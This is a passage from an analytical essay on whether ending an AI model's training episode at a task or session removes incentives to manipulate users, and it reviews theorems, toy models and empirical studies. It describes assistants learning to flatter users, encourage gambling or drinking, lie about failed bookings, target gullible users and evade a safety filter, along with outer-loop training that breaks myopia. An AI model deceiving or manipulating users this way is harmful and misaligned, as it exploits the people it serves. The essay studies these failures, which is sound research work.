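### Influence that has time to repay its cost

A longer horizon also leaves more time for influence to make up for the reward lost in exerting it. Bob's case follows this pattern, and the paper's Theorem 1 extends it to all DR-MDPs that meet four conditions.

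- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the person has just two cognitive states, original and influenced.
- Every action has a certain result, with no element of chance.
- The person starts in the original state and changes only if the system takes a particular influence action, in a state that it can reach.
- The change is permanent.

Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an endless future. The theorem compares the r̄ that some policy earns after the change with the highest r̄ that any policy can earn without causing it. If

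r̄(after the change) − highest r̄(without the change) > ε

for some positive number ε, then the real-time reward objective creates an influence incentive at a sufficiently long horizon.

In the proof, the system needs a fixed number of steps to reach the point where it can change the person, and it loses at most a fixed amount of reward on the way. Averaged over ten steps, this loss may be large, but over a million it is close to zero. The advantage after the change recurs at every step, so averaging does not shrink it in the same way. Once the horizon is long enough, the total lead over any policy that never influences the person is greater than ε times the number of steps, so no such policy can be optimal.

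"Sufficiently long" could mean almost any length. If the persuasion permanently raised Maya's ratings by only 0.002 per turn, it would need 151 later turns to more than make up for the 0.3 it lost. At 0.00002 per turn, it would need just over 15,000. The theorem covers both cases, so it is compatible with the second premise. A developer could accept that influencing users becomes worthwhile at some horizon and still end the training horizon well before that point.

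Whether changing a user's preferences becomes worthwhile depends largely on whether the change lasts. Suppose that Maya's new taste for short reports fades, so the gain is 0.02 on the next turn and shrinks by a tenth on each turn after that. The gains then never total more than 0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long the horizon is, which is less than the 0.3 lost by persuading her. The assistant might do better by persuading her again from time to time, but that would bring further losses. Even Bob's case falls outside the theorem, because he returns to his natural state when the assistant does not act. The incentive to influence him follows from the calculation with his scores.

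The theorem doesn't guarantee safety at short horizons either, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary for an incentive to exist. It also describes only the best possible policy, which training might not find with real users, who change gradually and unpredictably.

### Harm that appears later

The third effect works the other way. A longer horizon can make influence less attractive because the reward then includes harm that a short horizon misses. In the clickbait model, which isolates this effect, a system with a one-step horizon serves clickbait because its horizon excludes the lower rewards that the disillusioned user gives afterwards. A planning depth of two or more removes the clickbait, while a longer episode only moves it to the last step, so a fifty-step episode would still have one step of clickbait.

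The strict test for an influence incentive, as formally defined, compares cognitive states only up to the one that supplies the last score, but the last action affects the state after that. Read literally, the definition excludes the effect of clickbait on the last step, so a one-step clickbait system has no influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless use such a system as an example of an influence incentive, so they evidently mean to include the state that follows the last action.

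Disillusioned users may also leave, and *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) points out that an app has fewer opportunities to win back a dissatisfied user. Training that adds up reward only within a session would miss much of the resulting loss, which consists mostly of sessions that never happen. Such losses were one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

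Later harm discourages influence only if it lowers the reward. People who click on clickbait notice that it was rubbish, and their behaviour shows it. Once influenced, Bob is pleased with every conspiracy theory, so a longer horizon only adds more scores of 100. If Maya came to want less from a report and never regretted it, her ratings would not show the harm at any horizon.

### A case where influence pays only for a while

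Carroll and colleagues adjusted a simple DR-MDP in nine ways, and in one version, setup 8, all three effects appear as the horizon grows. The system chooses between inaction and influence at the start and must repeat that choice at every step. If it chooses influence, the first action leaves the user unchanged and the second changes them.

Steps are numbered from s = 0. In the original state, the user gives 1 for inaction and −10 for influence. In the influenced state, the user gives −10 for inaction and 11 − s for influence. The first score for influence in the influenced state is 9, at s = 2. The score then falls by 1 with each step and is negative after s = 11.

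| Horizon | Score for the latest influence action | Total with influence | Total with inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| 2 | −10 | −20 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | −11 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | −3 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 24 | 10 |
| 15 | −3 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | −4 | 15 | 16 |

At horizon 1, influence is impossible because one action cannot change the user. At horizons 2 to 5, influence is possible but earns less reward than inaction. At horizons 6 to 15, it earns more, so there is an incentive to influence the user. From horizon 16 onwards, it again earns less than inaction.

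The boundaries can also be found with algebra. For horizons longer than 2, the total with influence is

−20 + (9 + 8 + 7 + …) = −½H² + 11½H − 41

Inaction earns H. Influence is therefore better when

−½H² + 10½H − 41 > 0

The left side is zero at about H = 5.2 and H = 15.8 and positive in between, so changing the user's preferences is worthwhile at whole-number horizons from 6 to 15. The return to inaction at 16 is consistent with Theorem 1. The influenced user's scores keep falling, so the long-run average after the change never exceeds the 1 per step that inaction earns.

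Small changes in the scores move these boundaries. One table in the paper gives the influenced scores as 10 − s instead of 11 − s, one point less per step. With those scores, influence is strictly better than inaction only at horizons 7 to 12. The two tie at horizons 6 and 13, so there is no influence incentive there under the strict test, because inaction is also optimal.

The result also depends on requiring the system to repeat its first choice. Suppose instead that the system could wait, and that the scores for influence followed the same sequence whenever the influence began. In an episode of 20 steps, it could do nothing for ten steps and then influence the user for the last ten. It would score 10 + 24 = 34, compared with 20 for doing nothing in all 20 steps. The user's later regret would fall outside the episode, just as the harm from clickbait on the last step does. A long episode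 therefore discourages this kind of influence only if the system must start early or its score includes the later consequences.

### Other patterns

Setup 8 shows one of many ways the best policy can change with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues classify influence at each horizon as impossible, possible but not optimal, or optimal, and trace how a given kind of influence changes class as the horizon changes.

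| Pattern as the horizon grows | Example |
|---|---|
| Possible but never optimal | Bob, if his influenced state scored everything at −100 |
| Not optimal, then optimal | Bob, with his actual scores |
| Optimal, then not optimal | Clickbait, with a planning depth |
| Impossible, then not optimal, then optimal | Setup 8 with a steady score of 10 after the change |
| Impossible, then not optimal, then optimal, then not optimal | Setup 8 |

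Carroll and colleagues expect many real kinds of influence to follow the fourth pattern, in which influence takes time to carry out, then more time to make up for the lost score, and is worthwhile at every longer horizon. With the steady score of 10, it is worthwhile from horizon 5 onward. If most preference shaping follows this pattern, a short enough cut-off will exclude it. The paper has no data on how common the pattern is.

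The paper also contains a contrived example in which the better option never settles. Influence earns 1 at every step, while inaction earns a very small amount at the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is therefore ahead at every odd horizon, and inaction is slightly ahead at every even one. The paper describes such flipping as very unlikely in practice, but the example proves that a test at one horizon need not reveal anything about the next.

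### Several kinds of influence at once

A real assistant could influence its users in many ways, and a single horizon applies to them all. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a recommender system that can either mislead people with clickbait or encourage addiction. The system can discover clickbait with a horizon of one step. Addiction takes longer to create but may then bring in reward for a long time. Lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait may therefore make addiction worthwhile, while shortening it to discourage addiction may bring clickbait back.

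Combining the examples above shows how this affects the choice of a cut-off. Suppose one system could use clickbait, the influence in setup 8 and the persuasion in Maya's case, that none of these affected the others, and that clickbait followed the planning-depth version.

| Horizon | Clickbait | Setup 8 | Persuading Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays | Impossible | Does not pay |
| 2 to 5 | Does not pay | Does not pay | Does not pay |
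| 6 to 15 | Does not pay | Pays | Does not pay |
| 16 | Does not pay | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| 17 or more | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |

The only horizons with no profitable influence are 2 to 5 and 16. A developer who tested the system at 4 and 16 and found no influence might wrongly assume that the horizons in between were safe, when influence is profitable at ten of those eleven. Extending the horizon from 15 to 16 removes one incentive, and extending it to 17 adds another.

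Real cases will be less neat, since one kind of influence can make another easier. For example, an assistant that has won a user's trust may need fewer turns to change their mind. A developer also cannot draw up such a table in advance without knowing every kind of influence the system might discover.

### The gap that the second premise needs

The proposal to stop at a task or session needs a cut-off H that is long enough for collaboration to repay its cost but too short for influence to do so. If collaboration begins to pay at horizon c, and the earliest profitable influence begins to pay at horizon b, the condition is

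c ≤ H < b

This assumes that once influence becomes worthwhile, it stays worthwhile at longer horizons, as in Maya's case. In setup 8, influence is worthwhile only within a window of horizons, and horizons beyond that window are safe again, but relying on them would mean assuming that the user's later regret will be reflected in the reward.

Asking Maya about her readers becomes worthwhile at a horizon of two turns, since it loses 0.4 and then gains 0.5. Persuasion becomes worthwhile at 17. Any cut-off from 2 to 16 turns therefore rewards the question but not persuasion, and this range includes both the session, with three turns left, and the task, with ten. If persuasion followed Bob's scores instead, it would become worthwhile at a horizon of three turns, and only a cut-off of exactly two turns would reward the question alone. With the user who becomes easier to please, influence becomes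 worthwhile at two turns, so any cut-off that rewards the question also rewards influence.

A more persuasive assistant can lower the threshold. If each later turn gained 0.04 instead of 0.02, persuading Maya would become worthwhile at a horizon of nine turns. Training over the ten-turn task would then reward persuasion, with a net gain of 0.06, although the session would still be too short to do so. But persuasion displaces useful work, and a more capable assistant would do better work. If the loss from persuasion also doubled, from 0.3 to 0.6, persuasion would again become worthwhile only at 17 turns. The effect of greater general ability on the threshold therefore depends on whether the assistant improves faster at persuading or at helping.

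The kind of collaboration also matters, because a careful outline may need a longer horizon than a question does to become worthwhile. If Maya's outline became worthwhile only at a horizon of ten turns, and the stronger persuasion at nine, a developer could not reward the outline without also rewarding the persuasion. The theory allows for a gap between c and b but does not guarantee one. The size of the gap depends on how quickly real people change their minds and how much better they then rate the assistant.

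## Can influencing the user pay off within one task or session?

Persuading Maya did not produce a net gain in reward within her task because, in the invented figures, it raised her ratings by only 0.02 on each later turn. Whether real influence produces a gain sooner depends on how fast people change their minds, how long the change lasts and when the assistant is rewarded for it. An assistant might change someone's mind in ten minutes and gain nothing from it for weeks, or it might earn approval immediately without changing the user's mind, by agreeing with a view they already held. Influence can produce a gain within a session only if the reward arrives before the session ends, and the change in the user's mind need not last beyond then.

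### Training an assistant to win thumbs-ups

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained assistants to win approval from simulated users in conversations of only one or two turns. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and seldom behaved badly before this training.

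Their training method, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), learns from separate examples of good and bad replies. This suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat app, because users judge each reply without comparing it with another. In each round, the assistant held a batch of conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated every reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations by average rating counted as thumbs-ups, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. KTO made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and the updated assistant then held the next batch. In a two-turn conversation, both replies shared one average, so the first reply earned credit for how the user felt at the end.

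| Setting | Turns | The user's situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Wants to do something harmful, such as drinking or gambling | To encourage it |
| Booking help | 2 | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | 2 | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user into trying it |
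| Political questions | 1 | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in three Gemma 2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

In therapy talk and political questions, the assistant earned its reward by agreeing with what the user already wanted or believed. Lying about a booking also earned an immediate reward, because it gave the user a false belief. In the two-turn settings, the assistant also learned to change what users wanted. After a failed booking, it might ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the advice setting, the simulation gave users who took the risk a good experience, so they rated the assistant's reply more highly just one turn after it changed their minds.

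### Finding users to exploit

Many people would object if a chatbot encouraged them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and a group who rewarded good advice. Before each conversation, the assistant read notes formatted like an AI's memory, which described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the assistant and the others as independent.

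Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also identify gameable users from notes that didn't mention gullibility. In a test with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to target the gameable users even faster.

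The assistant could also identify gameable users without notes. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to tell them apart by talking to them, and 75% of its conversations with gameable users became harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. When the opening messages differed only subtly, it struggled in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones. A clarifying question needs about the same one extra turn to be worthwhile. A horizon long enough to reward asking Maya who her readers are is therefore also long enough to reward probing her for weaknesses.

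Ending the episode with the session would not stop this kind of targeting, because notes from earlier sessions could still help the assistant choose whom to exploit.

### Safeguards that worked only in part

Williams and colleagues added examples from two public safety datasets to each round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk. They did improve the assistant's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the truth), so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

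The other safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In therapy conversations, it caught most of the harmful replies, but the assistant still learned to give harmful replies from the borderline cases that remained.

The filter's effect on booking help matters most for the second premise. The filter stopped the assistant from learning to lie about bookings, which was the easiest way to win approval. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. This tactic also won approval within two turns, but by changing what the user wanted.

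### What the simulation leaves open

Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can arise in plausible situations, and they did not try to estimate how often it would. They concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, since the booking tool always fails and taking a harmful risk leads to better feedback. No real users took part, partly because testing these settings on people would raise ethical problems. Their defence is that an assistant can learn to target users who reward harmful behaviour even if only a small minority do so. That is a reasonable answer for therapy talk, where some people would plausibly approve of being told what they want to hear. It is weaker for the advice setting, because the researchers wrote the good experience after a risky choice into the simulation.

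They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective over long horizons. The experiment is good evidence that a short horizon does not prevent harmful influence, but it does not establish whether a longer one makes that influence worse.

### Approval from real users

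Meta ran a closer test of real approval on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained versions of the chatbot to score well on this prediction and on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

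The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts. Its tone was more cheerful, and its score from the helpfulness model fell by 16%. Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and the share of this version's replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. It sometimes said goodbye when the user had shown no sign of leaving. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", as the version without this reward.

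Saying goodbye too early is much milder than encouraging a gambler, and Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently. Their result does confirm that training on real approval can reward behaviour that raises the score more than it helps the user. An early goodbye also gives up any reward the rest of the conversation might have earned, so a reward covering the whole session might have discouraged it.

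A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

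OpenAI trains its models by scoring their responses with a mix of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. It also found that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. Because OpenAI changed several things at once and called this an early assessment, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

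OpenAI's checks missed the problem for much the same reason. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company released it. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. This resembles the clickbait problem, in which the harm appears only after the score has been given.

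Companies can also extend the horizon when they choose which model to release. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot that learned from one reply at a time, while its developers compared new versions by how much people used them over a week. One version raised the amount of use among active users by 18.2%. Even if training rewards each reply separately, choosing the version that people use most over a week favours behaviour that brings them back.

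### When persuasion is the task

In sales, the developer rewards influence directly. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent on conversations with simulated customers, using data from 31,000 real sales dialogues. At the end of each conversation, the agent earned a bonus if another language model judged that the customer meant to buy, minus penalties for banned terms and false promises. The training did not discount later rewards, and the agent also earned a small reward at each turn for suitable length and avoiding repetition.

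To test the value of the longer horizon, the researchers trained another version on single turns, scoring each turn for compliance and progress towards a sale.

| Sales agent | Customers who agreed to buy | Compliance score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.23% | 59.11 | 11.41 |
| Trained on single turns | 21.64% | 60.09 | 12.02 |
| Trained on whole sessions | 24.44% | 66.72 | 9.91 |

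Training on whole sessions improved sales, while training on single turns did not. The session-trained agent also broke fewer rules, so it did not win the extra sales by making more false promises. This kind of persuasion evidently takes more than one turn, but it fits easily within a session of about ten.

The gain over single-turn training is only 2.8 percentage points, and the customers are simulated. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the simulator's conversion rates and those in real sales calls, across 50 combinations of products and customers. This is evidence that the simulator predicts which products sell, but it does not show that the trained agent would sell more to real people. Yang and colleagues also warn that such an agent could manipulate customers' preferences. Ending the training horizon at the session would not prevent this, because the sale counts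 toward the session's score.

Experiments on real people show that a language model can produce this kind of result without special training. In one part of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), people chatted for about ten minutes and five turns with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the model increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The model was following instructions and received no reward, but an assistant rewarded for donations during training would have received its reward in the same session.

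### How fast opinions move

A short conversation about a public policy can also change people's opinions of it. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes and six turns. Ordinary members of the public shifted these ratings by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and had about eight hours of paid preparation, shifted them by 8.3 points. AI models shifted them by about 14.

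The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. An assistant that writes long replies can therefore change opinions in a few turns, even without good evidence.

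These participants had agreed to a conversation about the issue, whereas Maya would be trying to finish her report. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a situation closer to hers in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

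Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects would change the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The uncertainty range for the 1-point change includes zero, although covert persuasion's effect on the full set of questions was statistically significant.

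Most of the covert group heard little of the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to mention it. When basic income came up, the sentences naming it totalled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

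But low exposure explains only part of this. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect. In this study, gradual influence over many sessions, the danger a session cut-off is supposed to address, was weaker than one concentrated attempt.

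That makes influence across sessions look less rewarding than it could be in theory, but only for this kind of persuasion. The chatbot had instructions to be discreet, and training had not selected for the arguments or moments that worked best. Unlike a view on basic income, a taste in reports is something an assistant could try to shape on every turn of Maya's task without changing the subject.

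### How long the change lasts

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. If an assistant were rewarded at the end of the original session, this later fading would not reduce its reward.

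Fading matters for later rewards, but perhaps less than one might expect. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, people discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Their views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the shift had shrunk by 40%, to 0.101.

Suppose Maya's new taste for short reports faded at the same steady rate and she still sent twelve messages a week. The assistant's gains from persuading her would then total at most about 1.4, whereas a permanent change would keep earning reward for as long as she used the assistant. But the assistant would need only 17 later turns to make up for the initial loss of 0.3, compared with 16 if the change were permanent. Fading at this rate limits the total gain over several months but makes almost no difference within a task that lasts a week or two.

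Some effects may fade faster at first. In the covert experiment, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. Velez and colleagues caution that these groups depend on what people chose to talk about, so fading may not fully explain the difference.

### When the reward arrives

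Putting the cases side by side shows how little speed and persistence reveal about the timing of reward.

| Kind of influence | Time it takes | How long it lasts | When the reward would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | No change of mind needed | Does not apply | Same turn |
| Lying about a booking | One reply | Until the user finds out | Same turn |
| Nudging an undecided user | One turn | Not measured | Next turn |
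| Making a sale | About ten turns | Not measured | End of the session |
| Winning a donation | About five turns | Not detectable after 4.5 months | End of the session |
| Changing a view on policy | About six turns | About a seventh left after 5 to 10 months | Only if the new view raises later ratings |
| Making the user easier to please | Not measured | Not measured | Later turns and sessions |

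The experiments on political opinion show that a chatbot can change people's views quickly, but an assistant trained on ratings would probably gain nothing from doing so. Someone persuaded to support basic income has no obvious reason to give higher ratings to help with a spreadsheet. Persuasion may even lower ratings. Velez and colleagues gave the same opening messages to the covert and the openly persuasive chatbots and scored the replies with a model that predicts users' preferences. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, which suggests that arguing openly immediately lowers reward. People in the covert group were also slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, although they sent about as many messages as the others during the experiment.

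None of these studies measured how much more highly people rate an assistant's later replies once it has changed their tastes, which is the gain per turn in Maya's example.

A defender of the second premise can point to this gap. Agreeing with someone is different from changing them, and most of the quick rewards in the table come from agreement, deception or a single decision. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call the behaviour in their experiments "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", an older term that they think suits deeper and more lasting changes to a user's preferences or values.

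Some evidence also suggests that agreement leaves people's views largely unchanged. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments with chatbots meant to either strengthen or weaken people's political views. The chatbots made people less confident for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could make people more confident. If flattery works the same way, it earns its reward immediately and changes the user little. Lasting changes in taste might still take many sessions to produce and many more to yield a net gain in reward, as the premise requires.

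This reply works only if the premise is narrowed. If preference shaping includes any change in what a user wants, talking a traveller out of a trip counts, and in simulation that was rewarded within two turns. The premise is plausible for lasting changes in taste, which nobody has yet shown to be rewarded within a session, but it is false for influence in general. Shortening the horizon further would not help with flattery or lies, which are rewarded in the same turn. MONA, a method that trains on one step at a time, has the same limit.

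A session is too short to catch some of these faults. A traveller whose assistant lied about a flight may discover the truth only at the airport, long after the session has ended and the assistant has received its reward. A cut-off at the end of the task would count the traveller's anger, if the task was to get them on the plane and the developer waited for the outcome. But it would also count more of the reward from persuasion. The effects of persuasion have faded slowly enough in measurements so far that a change in Maya's tastes on Monday would still be almost intact by Friday.

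## Does ending the episode remove the incentive to affect later sessions?

The third premise concerns the training procedure. Suppose that persuading Maya on Monday would raise her ratings for months. According to the proposal, an assistant trained one session at a time gains nothing from this, because the reward for Monday's replies counts only what happens by Monday evening. That is true only if nothing else in the developer's procedure lets Friday's results change how the assistant behaves on Mondays.

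In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a unit that seems natural to the developer, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot, and the developer gives reward at the end of it. The incentivized episode is the span of time that training pressures the model to optimise, so a model that ignored consequences within it would lose reward. A developer can choose the intuitive episode freely, but the incentivized episode depends on the whole training procedure.

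Carlsmith notes that the length of training sets a firm upper limit on the horizon. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no consequence that arrives more than six months after an action can have affected training. Within that limit, the horizon can be longer than it looks. Training a language model to predict the next token also rewards it for preparing to predict later ones, because its computations at one token feed into those later predictions.

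### A test for incentives that should stay hidden

Krueger and colleagues built very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether a supposedly myopic learner pursues later reward. In one, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
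|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more immediately, whatever the learner did last time. Cooperating raises the next reward by 1, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ = 0, the learner should defect. Cooperation is therefore the warning sign, because it means the learner is giving up present reward for later reward it was not supposed to count. If each step were one of Maya's sessions, cooperating would be like persuading her.

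The basic learner passed the test. It used REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second layer of selection on top of ordinary training. Their main outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same and each learner still had γ = 0, yet large populations often learned to cooperate.

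The outer loop scored each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval. A learner that happened to cooperate often had probably cooperated on the step before, so it scored well and the outer loop copied it. Failures became more common with larger populations, which made such learners more likely to turn up, and with shorter intervals, which gave the outer loop more chances to copy them.

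Learners sometimes failed even when the outer loop compared them after every step, so its longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is collecting the benefit. Two further experiments separated these causes. When a different outer loop summed reward over the last few steps, cooperation appeared only if the sum covered more than one step. With no outer loop, myopic Q-learning kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

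Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. Because the learner tends to repeat itself, most of its defections follow other defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. The estimates therefore mix the effects of the present and previous choices, and the estimate for cooperating can be about as high as the one for defecting.

Carlsmith wonders whether ordinary policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, might sometimes make a similar mistake. If a learner cannot tell whether it has started in a good or a bad episode, a good one brings more reward than expected, and training reinforces whatever the learner did in it. This extra credit should cancel out over many samples, because it goes to whichever action the learner happens to take. Comparing several replies from the same starting point, as GRPO does, removes it more directly,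 since every reply goes to the same Maya in the same mood.

### Moving learners between users

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel in separate copies of the environment, and each learner moves to a different copy after every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the sacrifice gives the first learner no advantage in the outer loop. With an assistant, Maya would talk to one version on Monday and a different one on Wednesday.

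In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was small populations compared at very short intervals. With ten learners and a comparison after every step, up to 20% of choices were still cooperative.

Ending the episode did not work well at removing this incentive in a simulation of news recommendation. Each article the system shows makes the type of user who sees it more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see visit more often while others visit less. The system is rewarded for predicting which article a user will click, so it can improve its accuracy either by learning about its users or by making them more predictable.

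Krueger and colleagues ran this simulation 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without. The outer loop made the system accurate sooner, but it also moved users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of one type of user. At the same level of accuracy, the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below, so perhaps only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

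Krueger and colleagues designed the environment so that the simulated users would change in any case. They tested whether the outer loop would increase the change, and it did. Context swapping worked in the toy problems but failed in the setting that most resembles a real product, which is more worrying for the third premise.

### Value estimates that run past the end

The training algorithm can also preserve the incentive to affect later sessions, though this is less visible. Many algorithms learn both a policy and a value estimate, which is a forecast of the return still to come from a given situation. They then use this forecast in place of rewards that have not arrived yet, which is called bootstrapping. If the forecast covers the time after the session, the training horizon extends past the session's end.

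Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend exactly this for some tasks. Developers often train a simulated robot in short stretches only to give it varied practice, although they want it to walk indefinitely. If training treats the end of each stretch as the end of the task, the robot learns that nothing after it matters. The remedy is partial-episode bootstrapping, which adds a forecast at the cut-off:

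v(s) = E[ G(t:T) + γ^(T−t) · v(S_T) ]

Here v(s) is the value of the situation s at time t, G(t:T) is the return up to the time limit T, and v(S_T) is the forecast of the return after the limit. The learner adds this forecast when the episode stops because of the time limit, but not when the task itself ends, for example because the robot falls over.

With this method, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. But the method would defeat the purpose of a developer who wants the horizon to end at the session, because it would reward effects on later sessions. With γ = 0.99, persuading Maya at turn 2 loses about 0.26 if reward stops with Monday's session, but gains 1.68 if an accurate forecast of the reward from all later turns is added at the end of the session. The training data would not need to include two sessions in a row,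 because the algorithm could learn what a typical turn is worth after persuasion and extend that indefinitely.

To close this route, a developer has to treat the end of a session as a true ending, with no reward counted after it. Even that may not be enough if the value estimate ignores how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues show why with a grid in which a learner has three moves to reach a goal worth 50 or another worth 20, and each move subtracts 1. Their standard learner treats running out of time as a true ending, but it isn't given the time remaining. It learns that a square next to the larger goal is worth 49, then uses that value to estimate the worth of squares farther away. By their formula, a square four moves away would be worth about 12, although the learner could not reach the goal from there in three moves.

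"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" recommends showing the learner how much time remains, which has a drawback for assistants. When the paper's hopping robot was given the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain a little extra distance. An assistant that knew which turn was Maya's last could likewise learn to gloss over a gap in her draft on that turn. The developer could avoid this by giving the number of remaining turns to the value estimate, which is used only in training, and withholding it from the assistant.

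Scoring only completed conversations is simpler. Pardo and colleagues note that methods such as REINFORCE avoid this leak because they use the full return instead of a forecast. GRPO, which Qian and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues used, also avoids it because it compares the scores of finished conversations. Adding a bonus for expected later sessions, as Mazoure and colleagues did on purpose, would bring the leak back.

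### Choosing versions by return visits

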